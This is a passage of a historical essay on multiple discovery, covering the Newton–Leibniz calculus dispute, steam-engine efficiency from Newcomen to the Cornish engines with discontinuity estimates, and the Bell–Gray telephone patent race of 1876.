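Newton's long treatise of 1671 did not appear until 1736, nine years after his death. Guicciardini gives several reasons for the delay. The Great Fire of London had depressed the book trade. Attacks on his 1672 paper on light and color had put Newton off publishing. He also wanted a reputation for certainty, which his use of infinitely small quantities might have damaged.

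The notebooks are a better guide to the dates than later memories. The Grub Street Project's *Isaac Newton* quotes Newton's recollection that he got into the inverse method, for finding areas, in May 1666, but Guicciardini dates Newton's proof of the theorem behind it to 1665. Leibniz used the integral sign in a manuscript of October 29, 1675, which L&R Uddannelse's *Leibniz manuskript med introduktion af integraltegn* (2019) reproduces. According to the Mathematical Association of America, his manuscript of November 21 combined the sign with dx and gave the product rule. By autumn 1676 he had the general rule d(xⁿ) = nxⁿ⁻¹dx.

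### The Royal Society's report

In 1699 Nicolas Fatio de Duillier, a follower of Newton, accused Leibniz of plagiarism, but others smoothed the matter over. John Keill, an Oxford mathematician, repeated the charge in the Royal Society's journal in 1708. *The Newton–Leibniz Calculus Controversy, 1708–1730* (Guicciardini, 2017) recounts that Leibniz, himself a fellow of the society, asked it for protection in December 1711, and that the society, whose president was Newton, appointed a committee on March 6, 1712. The committee took about fifty days to draft its report, the *Commercium Epistolicum*, a collection of letters with commentary.

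The report, which the society gave away in early 1713, named Newton as the first inventor. It called the two methods "one and the same" except in name and notation, and strongly suggested that Leibniz had taken what he needed from English letters and papers. Newton was its main author, writing the preface, selecting the extracts and adding hostile footnotes. He reviewed the report anonymously in the society's journal in 1715. In a draft of the review, transcribed by the Newton Project, he wrote that "Mr Newton" had taken his analysis further before 1669 than anybody had since taken the differential method.

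Leibniz also argued his case anonymously, in an unsigned leaflet he circulated in July 1713. It quoted an unnamed "leading mathematician", who was his ally Johann Bernoulli. Bernoulli argued that Newton must have found fluxions after Leibniz published in 1684, since Newton's dot notation appeared neither in the letters nor in his *Principia* of 1687. Newton's manuscripts of 1665–66 disprove this.

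Newton and Leibniz disagreed about what the invention was. Newton played down notation and the rules for tangents, saying that Fermat, Gregory, Barrow and René-François de Sluse already had the essentials. He based his own claim on finding areas by infinite series. Leibniz replied that series had nothing to do with the differential calculus, by which he meant the notation and rules he had published. In a draft transcribed by the Newton Project, Newton answered that series and fluxions were "two branches of one general method".

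### How independent they were

The report was right that Newton came first, but Leibniz's manuscripts contradict its suggestion of theft. Leibniz had his notation and basic rules by the end of 1675, months before Newton first wrote to him. Hall and Guicciardini both consider it settled that he worked independently.

Leibniz's visit to London in October 1676 is the most suspicious episode. He called on Collins and, according to History of Information, copied parts of *De analysi*. In a draft held by Cambridge Digital Library, Newton asked whether anybody could suppose that Leibniz had not wanted to see it. Newton wrote in the same draft that Leibniz saw his second letter on that visit, but in another draft in the library he wrote that Leibniz had left before receiving it and got it only the following spring. What Leibniz read at Collins's may have helped him with series, but it could not have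 been the source of his notation, which he had already been using for nearly a year.

Barrow's influence on Leibniz is harder to rule out. Leibniz always denied it, and in 1694 he told the Marquis de l'Hospital that Barrow had given him no help with his methods. But Nauenberg reports that notes in Leibniz's copy of Barrow's lectures show that he read one of the later theorems between 1674 and 1676. A geometrical proof that Leibniz published in 1693 also follows similar reasoning to Barrow's and uses essentially the same diagram, turned upside down.

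J. M. Child, who translated Barrow, thought that Barrow was the first inventor of calculus. In 1930 he doubted that Leibniz, or even Newton, would have completed it in his lifetime without Barrow. Dietrich Mahnke, who had examined the original manuscripts and Leibniz's copy of Barrow's book, concluded in 1926 that Leibniz had read only its beginning before making his discoveries. The notes cast doubt on Mahnke's account, but their dates are too imprecise to show that Leibniz's reading came before the invention. The proof of 1693 is good evidence that Leibniz later used Barrow without giving him credit, but it is little evidence of whether he had done so in 1675.

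Newton probably owed Barrow at least as much. In a draft transcribed by the Newton Project, he acknowledged that Barrow's lectures on figures generated by motion might have prompted his thinking, and Guicciardini considers it highly probable that they influenced Newton's rule for tangents. Newton and Leibniz therefore worked independently of each other but drew on the same earlier work. One would expect this if that work had put the next step within reach.

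Hall adds that such convergence was extremely common in seventeenth-century science. For example, John Napier and Jost Bürgi both invented logarithms, and several people observed the sky through telescopes in 1609. People at the time had no theory that led them to expect convergence, which helps explain why similar work could easily lead to accusations of plagiarism.

Because Newton published so late, calculus also resembles the Cavendish case, which Merton used as evidence for multiples. Newton's discovery stayed mostly hidden, and Leibniz made it about nine years later. This is imperfect evidence of independent discovery, since news of Newton's results on series circulated among correspondents in the 1670s. James Gregory may also have been close, as he was developing results similar to Newton's before he died in 1675, in his thirties.

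Many historians would object to the word "discovery". Guicciardini describes calculus as the outcome of a long process that earlier generations began and later ones finished, and Newton's and Leibniz's methods as different formalisms with different basic concepts. His account is a useful correction to the dispute over who invented calculus first. Still, both men built a general method that connected tangents to areas and could find areas by working backward from slopes. On that description they made the same invention, and calculus is a multiple discovery.

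### Whether the general method was a jump

Calculus clearly built on accumulated work. By 1670, a well-connected mathematician had access to Fermat's method of tangents, Wallis's work on areas and Barrow's theorem. Whether progress was smooth is harder to judge, because no series of measurements exists.

For the parabola y = x², Newton and Leibniz got the same correct answers as Fermat and Wallis: 2x for the slope of the tangent and x³/3 for the area under the curve. Even for tangents in general, their advance was not large. Barrow's lectures already included a procedure that kept only the first powers of the small quantities, which is close to what Newton did.

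The range of problems that one method could handle seems to have grown much more abruptly. On November 1, 1675, three days after he first wrote the integral sign, Leibniz noted that most of the theorems in the books of Cavalieri, Wallis, Gregory and Barrow followed immediately from his calculus.

Mathematicians also used the method to solve new problems. Since Galileo, they had tried and failed to find the shape of a hanging chain. Jacob Bernoulli posed the problem again in 1690, and his brother Johann solved it with Leibniz's calculus by 1691. Galileo had suggested that a parabola would come close, but the true curve is of the kind Descartes had excluded from geometry.

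Calculus therefore looks like a conceptual jump made from older ideas, though the jump was less sudden than giving it a single date would imply. Newton took about two years to put the method together, and it influenced other people's work mostly after 1684. The jump was also uneven. Leibniz's rules made finding tangents almost automatic, but there is still no comparable set of rules for finding every area. Bernoulli was so good at the techniques needed to find areas that in 1716 he anonymously claimed the integral calculus for himself.

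### The missing foundations

The part of invention that Abbott Usher called "critical revision" took much longer. In the early 1700s Michel Rolle attacked the foundations of the differential calculus at the Paris Academy of Sciences. *The Peculiar Destiny of Sentiment de Monsieur Leibnitz* (2024) describes how the mathematician Pierre Varignon wrote to Leibniz in May 1705, hoping he would intervene.

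The Irish philosopher George Berkeley made the best-known objection to fluxions in *The Analyst* (1734). Anyone using them treats o as nonzero in order to divide by it, then as zero in order to drop the leftover terms. Berkeley accepted that the answers were right but denied that this reasoning justified them. The same objection applies to Fermat's e.

Newton had seen the difficulty, and in the *Principia* he replaced infinitely small quantities with the limits that ratios approach as quantities vanish. According to Guicciardini, mathematicians considered this the most rigorous treatment until the 1820s, when Augustin-Louis Cauchy built calculus systematically on limits. Over a horizontal step h, the parabola's rise divided by its run is exactly 2x + h. The slope is the value this ratio approaches as h shrinks, so h never has to equal zero.

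Karl Weierstrass, who taught in Berlin from the 1850s, removed even the idea of movement from "approaches". In his definition, the ratio approaches 2x if, for any margin of error ε, however small, there is a distance δ such that the ratio is within ε of 2x for every nonzero h smaller than δ in size. For the parabola, choosing δ equal to ε always works. By then, mathematicians had been using the rules of calculus for nearly two centuries.

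## The steam engine: efficiency measured from Newcomen to the Cornish engines

From 1769, steam engineers recorded how much water a pumping engine raised for each bushel of coal, a measure James Watt later called the engine's duty. Monthly reports of duty in the Cornish mines continued until 1904. These records make the steam engine one of the few early inventions for which we can test whether performance rose smoothly.

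### From Papin's cylinder to Newcomen's engine

Steam takes up more than a thousand times as much room as the water it came from. When steam fills a closed vessel and then cools, it condenses and leaves a partial vacuum, and the atmosphere presses on the outside of the vessel at about 15 pounds per square inch. The first successful engines relied more on this pressure than on the push of the steam.

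In 1690 Denis Papin, a French Protestant who had worked for Christiaan Huygens and Robert Boyle, described a device that used steam and atmospheric pressure to move a piston. As Nuvolari (2004) explains in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, Papin boiled a little water in the bottom of a cylinder until the steam had raised the piston to the top, where a catch held it. When he let the cylinder cool and released the catch, atmospheric pressure drove the piston down, lifting a weight over a pulley. The device could not repeat the movement by itself, so it had no practical use. Its one vessel served as boiler, cylinder and condenser, and later inventors made their biggest gains by separating these functions.

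Thomas Savery patented a pump without a piston in 1698. Steam from a boiler filled an iron vessel and pushed the water in it up a pipe. An attendant then shut off the steam and poured cold water over the vessel. As the steam condensed, atmospheric pressure forced more water up from below. The pump could draw water up only 20 or 30 feet and push it about as far again, which was too little for deep mines. But it was cheap to install, and people were still building improved versions for small jobs at the end of the eighteenth century.

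Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger from Dartmouth, gave Papin's piston a separate boiler. In his engine of 1712, the piston hung from one end of a rocking beam and the pump rods from the other. The weight of the rods pulled the piston up while steam filled the cylinder below it. A jet of cold water inside the cylinder then condensed the steam, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down, raising the rods and the water. According to the University of Houston, the first engine lifted about 130 gallons a minute from a depth of 150 feet, producing about five and a half horsepower.

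### Why the engine came when it did

In the usual account, the steam engine could not be built until scientists understood air pressure. Evangelista Torricelli argued in the 1640s that the atmosphere has weight, Otto von Guericke used a vacuum under a piston to lift more than a ton, and Huygens and Papin looked for quicker ways to make the vacuum. Ferguson calls this sequence of ideas "an indispensable prerequisite" of Newcomen's engine.

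The historian Anton Howes once told the story this way but came to doubt it. In *Why wasn't the steam engine invented earlier?*, he describes a fountain that Salomon de Caus published in 1615. The sun heated copper vessels that held some water, and the expanding air and vapor drove the water up through the fountain. At night the vessels cooled and drew in more water from a cistern below. The fountain worked on much the same principle as Savery's pump, which came some eighty years later, even though de Caus did not know that air has weight and thought that nature would not allow a vacuum.

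The fountain is good evidence that people could use the effect without the theory. It is weaker evidence about Newcomen's engine, which also needed a well-sealed piston and a way to condense steam several times a minute. Howes accepts that Newcomen may well have read Papin. He also repeats a friend's story that Newcomen found the internal water jet by accident. Newcomen had been cooling the cylinder with a jacket of cold water, until some solder melted and the water leaked in, producing a vacuum almost at once.

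Demand helps explain why the engine appeared in Britain. Nuvolari cites the historian Graham Hollister-Short, who found that by 1600 miners in continental Europe could drain mines 700 or 800 feet deep with water-powered pumps that Britain had largely failed to adopt. British mine owners therefore had more use for a new kind of pump. Coal mines also had plenty of cheap fuel, so even a very wasteful engine was worth running.

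Newcomen was reportedly unaware of Savery's work when he began. Within about fifteen years of each other, the two men independently invented ways to raise water by condensing steam, but only Newcomen's engine had a piston that could drive other machinery. Whether they made the same invention therefore depends on how broadly it is defined. Savery's patent was broad enough to cover both engines, and they became partners.

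### Watt's separate condenser

Newcomen's cylinder had to be hot to fill with steam and cold to condense it. Each jet of water chilled the metal, so some of the next charge of steam condensed on the walls and only reheated them. This waste hardly mattered at a coal mine, but the copper and tin mines of Cornwall had to bring their coal from Wales by sea. The engineer William Pole reports in *A treatise on the Cornish pumping engine* (1844) that every large engine there burned £3,000 worth of coal a year.

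To improve the existing design, John Smeaton surveyed working engines in 1769, built an experimental one at his house, and varied one part at a time. Pole found no new component in Smeaton's engines. Better proportions alone had raised their duty by nearly half.

Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, also began with small changes. While repairing a model of Newcomen's engine, he tried a wooden cylinder, which would absorb less heat, and then injected a carefully measured amount of cold water. Keeping the cylinder hot saved coal, but because water boils at a lower temperature in a partial vacuum, some of the injected water turned to steam, which spoiled the vacuum and reduced the engine's power.

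In May 1765, by tradition on a Sunday walk, Watt thought of condensing the steam in a second vessel. A pipe connected this cold vessel to the cylinder, which could now stay hot, and a pump removed the water and air that collected. Watt also closed the top of the cylinder and used steam instead of the atmosphere to push the piston down. He patented the condenser in 1769, but the first full-size engines did not run until 1776. They needed accurately bored cylinders, which John Wilkinson's boring mill of 1774 could provide. Abbott Usher chose this invention to illustrate his theory, and it fits well because Watt's sudden idea came in the middle of a long process.

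Watt's known rivals came after he invented the separate condenser in 1765. Jonathan Hornblower patented an engine with two cylinders in 1781, and William Symington patented another design in 1787. James Pickard beat Watt to a patent on using a crank to turn a wheel. In 1782 Watt complained to his business partner, Matthew Boulton, that nature seemed to "put the same things in several people heads at once". These cases support Lemley's view that Watt had rivals in improving the steam engine, but they aren't evidence that anyone else was about to invent the separate condenser when he did.

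### The duty figures

A duty of 20 million means that an engine raised 20 million pounds of water by one foot, or did equivalent work, for each bushel of coal. The bushel is a measure of volume, so its weight varied with the coal. Smeaton's bushel of Newcastle coal weighed 84 pounds, whereas a bushel of Welsh coal in Cornwall weighed about 94. Raising Smeaton's figures by about 12% makes them comparable with the Cornish ones.

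The table combines measurements that Pole collected for Newcomen's and Watt's engines with Nuvolari's figures for Watt's early and mature designs. The entries from 1813 to 1835 come from *Lean's Engine Reporter*, the monthly record kept by a Cornish family, and the last entry is Pole's summary.

| Date | Engines | Average duty (millions) | Best duty (millions) | Bushel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1769 | 15 Newcomen engines near Newcastle | 5.6 | 7.4 | 84 lb |
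| 1772 | Smeaton's engine at Long Benton | – | 9.45 | 84 lb |
| 1776 | Watt's first engines | 18 | – | uncertain |
| 1778 | 2 Newcomen engines at Poldice, Cornwall | 7.0 | – | probably 94 lb |
| 1780s | Watt's mature design | 26 | – | uncertain |
| 1793 | 17 Watt engines in Cornwall | 19.6 | – | probably 94 lb |
| 1798 | 21 Watt engines in Cornwall | 15.8 | 27.5 | probably 94 lb |
| 1813 | 29 Cornish engines | 19.5 | 26.4 | 94 lb |
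| 1820 | 46 Cornish engines | 28.7 | 41.3 | 94 lb |
| 1828 | 57 Cornish engines | 37.1 | 76.8 | 94 lb |
| 1835 | 51 Cornish engines | 47.8 | 91.7 | 94 lb |
| By 1844 | Cornish engines | over 50 | over 100 | 94 lb |

No duty measurement from Newcomen's lifetime seems to survive. Pole thought Newcomen's engine was nearly as good by 1720 as it would be until Smeaton improved it, so the survey of 1769 is probably a fair guide to the earlier engines too. Watt's figures of 18 and 26 million are what his engines could do in good condition. The averages from Cornwall are lower because they include small, old and badly kept engines.

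Duty converts easily into thermal efficiency, the share of the heat in the fuel that an engine turns into useful work. A pound of good coal gives off about 14,000 British thermal units of heat, and each unit is equivalent to 778 foot-pounds of work. A 94-pound bushel therefore holds 94 × 14,000 × 778, or about one billion foot-pounds. For an engine with a duty of 25 million,

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{25{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 2.5\%$$

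By the same calculation, with the lighter bushel, the average engine of 1769 was about 0.6% efficient. Smeaton's reached 1%, and the Cornish record of 1835 was about 9%. Nuvolari also puts Watt's engine at about 2.5%, but elsewhere gives a rule of thumb, 0.15% per million of duty, that would put Watt's engine at 3.75%. That rule assumes a bushel with only two-thirds as much heat, which might be right for a light bushel of poor coal but not for the Welsh coal used in Cornwall.

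### How large Watt's step was

The discontinuity formula, which converts a jump into years of earlier progress, needs a duty figure for 1712, so suppose that Newcomen's first engine was as bad as the worst in Smeaton's survey, which had a duty of 3.22 million. By 1769 the best engine reached 7.44 million, a gain of 0.074 million a year. If Smeaton's own engines are left out, Watt's 18 million in 1776 was a rise of 10.56 million over the previous best, of which the trend would have supplied 0.52 million in seven years:

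$$\frac{10.56 - 0.52}{0.074} \approx 136 \text{ years}$$

With Smeaton's engine of 1772 included, the previous best was 9.45 million and the rate since 1712 was 0.104 million a year. Watt's gain was then 8.55 million, and the trend would have supplied 0.42 million of it in four years:

$$\frac{8.55 - 0.42}{0.104} \approx 78 \text{ years}$$

A third possible baseline is the pace of progress during Smeaton's three years of work. If progress had continued at that pace, engines would have reached Watt's level only about nine years later than they did. The table also gives results for exponential trends.

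| Earlier trend | Watt's jump, straight line | Watt's jump, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1712–1769, without Smeaton | 136 years | 53 years |
| 1712–1772, with Smeaton's engine | 78 years | 32 years |
| 1769–1772, Smeaton's pace only | 9 years | 4 years |

The same engine therefore counts as a large discontinuity, a substantial one or none at all. The AI Impacts rules would exclude the last row, because a single surprise like Smeaton's engine is not enough to establish a faster trend. That leaves a discontinuity of 78 or 32 years, either of which is substantial. Neither figure is robust, because the 1712 value is a guess. If Pole was right that the engine had barely improved since 1720, the earlier rate was close to zero and almost any advance would look enormous. The 78 years would also shrink to 60 if Watt's 18 million referred to a bushel of 94 pounds of coal.

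It is safer to say that Watt nearly doubled the best earlier duty within four years. Smeaton had just raised it by more than a quarter after half a century of little change, so progress had already sped up before Watt's engine ran.

The same choice of baseline affected how much Boulton and Watt earned. They charged mines a third of the value of the coal their engines saved. Pole explains that they measured the saving against two ordinary Newcomen engines, tested at Poldice in 1778 at a duty of 7 million. For a billion foot-pounds of work, such an engine needed 142 bushels of coal and a Watt engine with a duty of 20 million needed 50, so the charge was the price of about 31 bushels. Measured against a Smeaton engine with a duty of 10 million, it would have been the price of about 17. Watt admitted to Smeaton that "our own interest" made them leave the improved engines out. The mine owners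 had agreed to the terms, though they later complained about them.

### Whether Watt's patent delayed progress

Watt's patent would normally have lasted until 1783, but Parliament extended it to 1800. He had worded it as a set of principles instead of a particular design, and he later claimed that it covered any engine in which steam pushed the piston. Hornblower's engine performed about as well as Watt's, but Boulton and Watt opposed Hornblower's request to extend his patent and eventually demanded royalties from the mines that used his engines. In 1799 the courts upheld Watt's patent.

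The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue that Watt's patent clearly did harm, and estimate that his legal efforts set the industrial revolution back "by a decade or two". Nuvolari also considers the patent's effect on steam technology highly detrimental.

George Selgin and John Turner disagree. As *Intellectual Steam* (2010) summarizes their case, the law of the time did not allow patents on general ideas, so Watt's patent protected only the condenser. In *Strong Steam, Weak Patents* (2011), Selgin and Turner accept that high-pressure engines came only after 1800 but blame other causes, including a widespread belief that they were too dangerous. They suggest that the patent may even have hastened the development of high-pressure steam. In *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?* (2021), Bottomley uses new archival evidence to argue that Boulton and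 Watt were reluctant to sue and ultimately willing to license their technology.

The duty figures don't support a simple version of either argument. Watt's engines in Cornwall averaged 19.6 million in 1793, and the engines there averaged 19.5 million in 1813, thirteen years after the patent expired. If the patent had been the main obstacle to saving coal, one would expect some improvement by then. According to Nuvolari, the mine owners were content to stop paying royalties and let standards slip. In 1811 two engines at the Dolcoath mine were down to 8 million each, little better than Newcomen's engines.

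Yet Richard Trevithick introduced a successful high-pressure engine around 1800, just as Watt's patent ran out. It had no condenser and released its used steam into the air, so it was small and cheap but burned about a quarter more coal than Watt's. The duty figures would not show the benefit of such an engine, or the harm from any delay in its arrival. The patent probably held back condensing engines like Hornblower's, but it is much less certain that it held back high-pressure engines. Boldrin and Levine's claim that it delayed the whole industrial revolution by a decade or two goes well beyond this evidence. *Inventive activities, patents and early industrialisation* (MacLeod and Nuvolari, 2016) reports no consensus on whether early patent systems helped invention.

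### The Cornish engineers

In 1811 a group of Cornish mine managers asked Joel Lean, a fellow manager, to measure their engines and publish the results every month. *Lean's Engine Reporter* gave each engine's dimensions, load, speed, coal consumption and duty. The managers wanted good practice to spread and engineers to compete.

The main technical advance was to use high-pressure steam expansively. Suppose that steam enters a cylinder for only the first quarter of the stroke and then expands to fill the rest. If its pressure falls in proportion as its volume grows, and the small pressure left in the condenser is ignored, the work it does compared with a full cylinder of steam is

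$$\tfrac14\,(1+\ln 4) \approx 0.60$$

If the steam supply is cut off a quarter of the way through the stroke and the steam is left to expand, a quarter of the steam does 60% of the work of a full cylinder, or 2.4 times as much per pound. Watt had suggested this expansive working in 1769, but he distrusted high pressure, and steam that starts near atmospheric pressure soon becomes too weak to be useful as it expands. Trevithick's boiler of about 1811 had its fire in a tube running through the water and allowed pressures of about 40 pounds per square inch. In 1812, at the Wheal Prosper mine, he combined high pressure, expansion and Watt's condenser in one engine. He did not patent it, so other engineers were free to copy it.

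Arthur Woolf, Trevithick's main rival, expanded the steam in two cylinders, one after the other. In 1825 the Wheal Alfred mine installed a two-cylinder engine and a single-cylinder one. Both reached a duty of about 42 million, and Cornish engineers settled on the single cylinder because it was cheaper to build and maintain. Two years later Samuel Grose insulated his engine thoroughly against heat loss, and the record rose again. Nobody knew who had made most of the other improvements. Pole, who knew the engines well, found it difficult to say "when, how or by whom" they had been made.

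Nuvolari calls this collective invention, a term the economist Robert Allen had used for English ironmakers who shared the results of their blast furnaces. Nuvolari gives three reasons why it suited Cornwall. Nobody had a theory good enough to predict how a new engine would perform, so engineers had to learn from existing ones. Investors often owned shares in several mines and gained when all of them pumped more cheaply. And the mines hired independent engineers one job at a time, so a good figure in the *Reporter* presumably helped advertise the engine's designer.

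Some of the rise in the averages could reflect which engines the managers chose to have reported, since the number grew from 21 in 1812 to 61 in 1838. But individual engines also improved. The duty of the Stray Park engine, which Boulton and Watt had built, rose from 16 million in 1811 to 32 million about three years later. Bridget Howard, a historian of the *Reporter*, has suggested that Woolf influenced the figures and that this was why Lean's sons began to publish separate reports in 1827. Nuvolari checked the engines that John Lean took with him, comparing their duty for four months before and after the split, and found no major change. This suggests that the figures for those engines were sound, but it doesn't rule out favorable reporting of Woolf's engines.

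Grose's improvement came closest to a jump in the Cornish series. The yearly record duty rose from 45.2 million in 1826 to 59.7 million in 1827 and 76.8 million in 1828. The 1827 rise was about nine years ahead of the straight-line trend since 1813, just short of a substantial discontinuity. Over the two years, the record gained 31.6 million, more than the duty of a Watt engine. This gain equals fewer years of earlier progress than it would have if the Cornish engineers had not already been improving their engines so quickly.

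Watt's improvement saved a mine owner more than five times as much coal as the one that began with Grose, although it raised duty by much less. To do a billion foot-pounds of work, Smeaton's engine burned about 106 bushels of coal and Watt's first engines about 56, a saving of 50. The best engine burned about 22 bushels for the same work in 1826 and 13 in 1828, a saving of 9.

### Compound engines and turbines

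The Cornish engineers thought of steam as a source of pressure. Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, showed in 1824 that the temperatures matter more. With temperatures measured from absolute zero, no engine can turn a larger share of its heat into work than

$$1-\frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

For steam at 100°C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 40°C (313 kelvin), the Carnot limit on efficiency is 16%. At the Cornish pressure of 40 pounds per square inch above atmospheric, steam is at about 140°C and the limit is 24%. The limit rose by half while the best duty more than tripled, so most of the gain came from engines getting closer to the limit. Carnot's book had no effect on engineers at the time.

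Higher pressures eventually made Woolf's arrangement worthwhile. When steam expands a long way in one cylinder, it cools the walls, and the next charge of steam wastes heat warming them, a milder form of Newcomen's problem. Compound engines spread the expansion, and so the cooling, over two or more cylinders. Nuvolari notes that this saves fuel only above about 60 pounds per square inch, which Cornish engines rarely reached. John Elder introduced compound engines in steamships in the early 1850s, and later ships expanded the steam through three cylinders in turn. By the end of the century, the best triple-expansion engines were roughly 15% efficient, equivalent to a duty of about 150 million.

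Charles Parsons built the first practical steam turbine in 1884. Steam turned its blades directly, without a piston. This first machine used far more steam than a good piston engine of the day, so it did not raise the efficiency record. The best coal-fired power stations now use turbines with steam at about 600°C and turn around 45% of the fuel's heat into electricity, more than seventy times the efficiency of the average engine that Smeaton surveyed in 1769.

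## The telephone: Bell, Gray and the patent race of 1876

A telegraph operator sends a message by switching an electric current on and off. To carry speech, the current has to rise and fall continuously with the sound. On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for a way of producing such a current. The same day, Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat (a notice that an inventor intended to apply for a patent later) for another way. The telephone has been a standard example of multiple discovery ever since, but since 1885 critics have accused Bell of taking part of his invention from Gray.

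### Why a telegraph cannot carry speech

Sound reaches the ear as rapid changes in air pressure. If p(t) is the amount by which the pressure is above or below normal at time t, a telephone needs a current of the form

$$i(t) = I_0 + c\,p(t)$$

where I₀ is a steady current and c is a constant. A telegraph key allows only two values, zero and full strength. A membrane that opens and closes the circuit once in each vibration will send the right number of pulses per second, so a listener hears the right pitch. But every pulse has the same strength, and the finer shape of the wave disappears. Two vowels sung on the same note differ mainly in that shape. Beauchamp (2010), in *Who Invented the Telephone?*, explains that the devices of the 1860s and early 1870s could therefore carry music but fell short of speech.

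### From several telegrams to one voice

Bell taught deaf pupils in Boston and knew a great deal about how people produce speech. Gray was an engineer whose company supplied Western Union, the largest American telegraph company. Both were trying to send several telegrams over one wire at once by giving each message its own musical tone. At the far end, a reed tuned to that tone would vibrate in response to it but not to the others.

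Bell explained in his patent why switching the current on and off limited this scheme. Suppose each transmitter closes the circuit half the time, and current flows whenever at least one is closed. With two transmitters running at unrelated rates, the current is off only a quarter of the time. With five, it is off 1/32 of the time, so the receivers get an almost steady current with little trace of the separate tones. Gradually varying currents instead add together, as sound waves do in air, and the tones survive. A voice is also a mixture of tones, so a current that could carry several telegrams this way could carry speech.

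According to Invention & Technology's *The Bell-Gray Controversy*, Bell first described turning sound waves into matching current waves on November 23, 1874. On June 2, 1875, his assistant, Thomas Watson, plucked a reed at one end of a line. Bell, listening at the other end, heard its overtones as well as its main note and realized that the wire could carry something as complicated as a voice. The next day he built a telephone in which a membrane moved a piece of iron near an electromagnet. The movement disturbed the magnetic field, which induced a varying current in the coil. Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry had independently discovered this effect, induction, in 1831. The current was so small that Bell's device produced only muffled sounds.

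Gray's telegraph receivers instead relied on the iron core of an electromagnet, which changes length slightly when the current changes and so makes a sound. This worked for tones, but it doubled their frequency, which made a speaker's voice sound unnaturally high. By February 1876 Gray had sketched an induction receiver much like Bell's, but he had not yet built a telephone because he was concentrating on his telegraph.

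### Bourseul, Reis and Meucci

Charles Bourseul proposed an electric telephone in a Paris journal in 1854. The U.S. Supreme Court later included a translation of his article in its record of the telephone litigation. Bourseul imagined a person speaking near a flexible disk that "alternately makes and breaks the connection with a battery", while a second disk far away copied its vibrations. He noticed that the received sound would have the same strength however loudly the person spoke, but thought this would do no harm.

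Philipp Reis, a German teacher, built a device on this principle and described it in 1861. A voice shook a membrane of pig's intestine, which pressed a strip of platinum against a metal contact and then released it. The receiver was a knitting needle inside a coil of wire, resting on a sounding box. Reis let the Physical Society in Frankfurt hear melodies sung in a house 300 feet away. He reported that most consonants came through fairly distinctly but the vowels did not.

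Reis came very close to a telephone that could transmit speech. He had written that a listener would get the same impression from any vibrations whose curve matched that of the original sound. According to Beauchamp, someone only had to weight an armature or stretch a diaphragm tighter for the contact to stay closed and the current to vary. With very careful handling, the instrument could then talk. But Reis and the people who wrote about him blamed its poor speech on imperfect workmanship, not on the contact switching the current on and off. His instruments were on sale by the mid-1860s, and textbooks described them. The Supreme Court found that nobody had made any progress toward speech with them in nearly fifteen years. Philip Van der Weyde copied them in New York in 1869 but, in the court's view, learned to make one talk only after Bell had succeeded. The parts were therefore available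 long before anyone used them properly, but people lacked the idea of a continuous current.

Antonio Meucci, an Italian-born machinist, claimed to have invented a speaking telegraph in Havana in 1849 or 1850. He filed a caveat in 1871 but never a full application, which he blamed on injuries from an explosion on the Staten Island ferry. The patent office did not examine caveats, so Meucci's is not evidence that his invention worked. His claim became well known only in the 1880s, when a group of Philadelphia investors formed a company around it. The claim failed in court.

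### February and March 1876

| Date in 1876 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 20 | Bell signs his application in Boston and swears to it |
| February 11 | Gray draws a telephone in his notebook |
| February 14 | Lawyers for Bell and Gray file their papers in Washington |
| February 19 | The patent office suspends Bell's application because it conflicts with Gray's caveat |
| February 24 | Bell travels to Washington |
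| March 7 | The patent office grants Bell's patent, and Bell returns to Boston |
| March 8 | Bell records an experiment with a liquid transmitter |
| March 10 | Bell speaks to Watson over a wire, and Watson understands him |

The shared filing date is less of a coincidence than it looks, because Bell and Gray did not have the same idea on the same day. Bell had built his first telephone eight months earlier and had sworn to his application in January. Gray was in Washington to file other applications and added the caveat while he was there.

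The suspension of February 19 would have given Gray three months to file a full application, after which the office would have investigated who invented the telephone first. Officials lifted it because they believed Bell's papers had arrived earlier on the 14th. The Delaware Gazette reports that the office marked Bell's application as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's caveat as the 39th, but that other evidence suggests Gray's arrived several hours before Bell's. The numbers may reflect only when a clerk processed the papers. American law gave a patent to the first inventor, not the first applicant, so a few hours' difference should not have mattered. In practice, it allowed Bell to avoid an investigation, and Gray withdrew his caveat on his lawyers' advice.

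On March 10 Bell said, "Mr. Watson—come here—I want to see you," into a liquid transmitter. Watson was down the hall, listening through the kind of induction receiver Bell had been using for months.

### The two liquid transmitters

Both men's liquid transmitters relied on Ohm's law, by which the current equals the voltage divided by the resistance. The resistance of a path through liquid is roughly

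$$R \approx \rho\,\frac{L}{A}$$

where ρ depends on the liquid, L is the distance the current travels through it, and A is the area through which it flows. Bell's design changed A. A needle attached to the membrane dipped into slightly acid water, and the deeper it went, the more of its surface touched the water. If the needle went 10% deeper, the current would rise by about 10%, ignoring any other resistance in the circuit.

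Gray's design changed L, the gap between the electrodes. Both electrodes were submerged, almost touching, and the voice moved one toward or away from the other. Narrowing the gap by 10% would raise the current by about 11%, and widening it by 10% would lower the current by about 9%. Gray's current would therefore have followed the voice a little less accurately, but the difference hardly matters for small movements.

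Bell's liquid transmitter spilled water and was very hard to adjust. Beauchamp cites the historian Bernard Finn, who concluded from experiments at the Smithsonian Institution in the 1960s that neither Bell's design nor Gray's worked well enough to be practical. Bell soon went back to induction and used it in the telephones he showed at the Philadelphia Centennial Exposition that summer. Gray never developed his liquid transmitter. Late in 1876 he applied for a patent on his own induction telephone, but the patent office refused it because Bell already had one.

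### Whether Bell copied Gray

Part of the accusation concerns a short passage in Bell's patent, which explains that a wire vibrating in mercury "or other liquid" will make the current undulate because the resistance falls as the wire goes deeper. Lysander Hill, a lawyer for a rival company, told the U.S. Supreme Court that Bell's lawyers had learned of Gray's caveat from the patent office and slipped this passage into the application between February 14 and 19. During oral argument in the Court's *Telephone Cases*, Justice Joseph Bradley restated the charge as a claim that Bell had "clandestinely obtained" Gray's invention.

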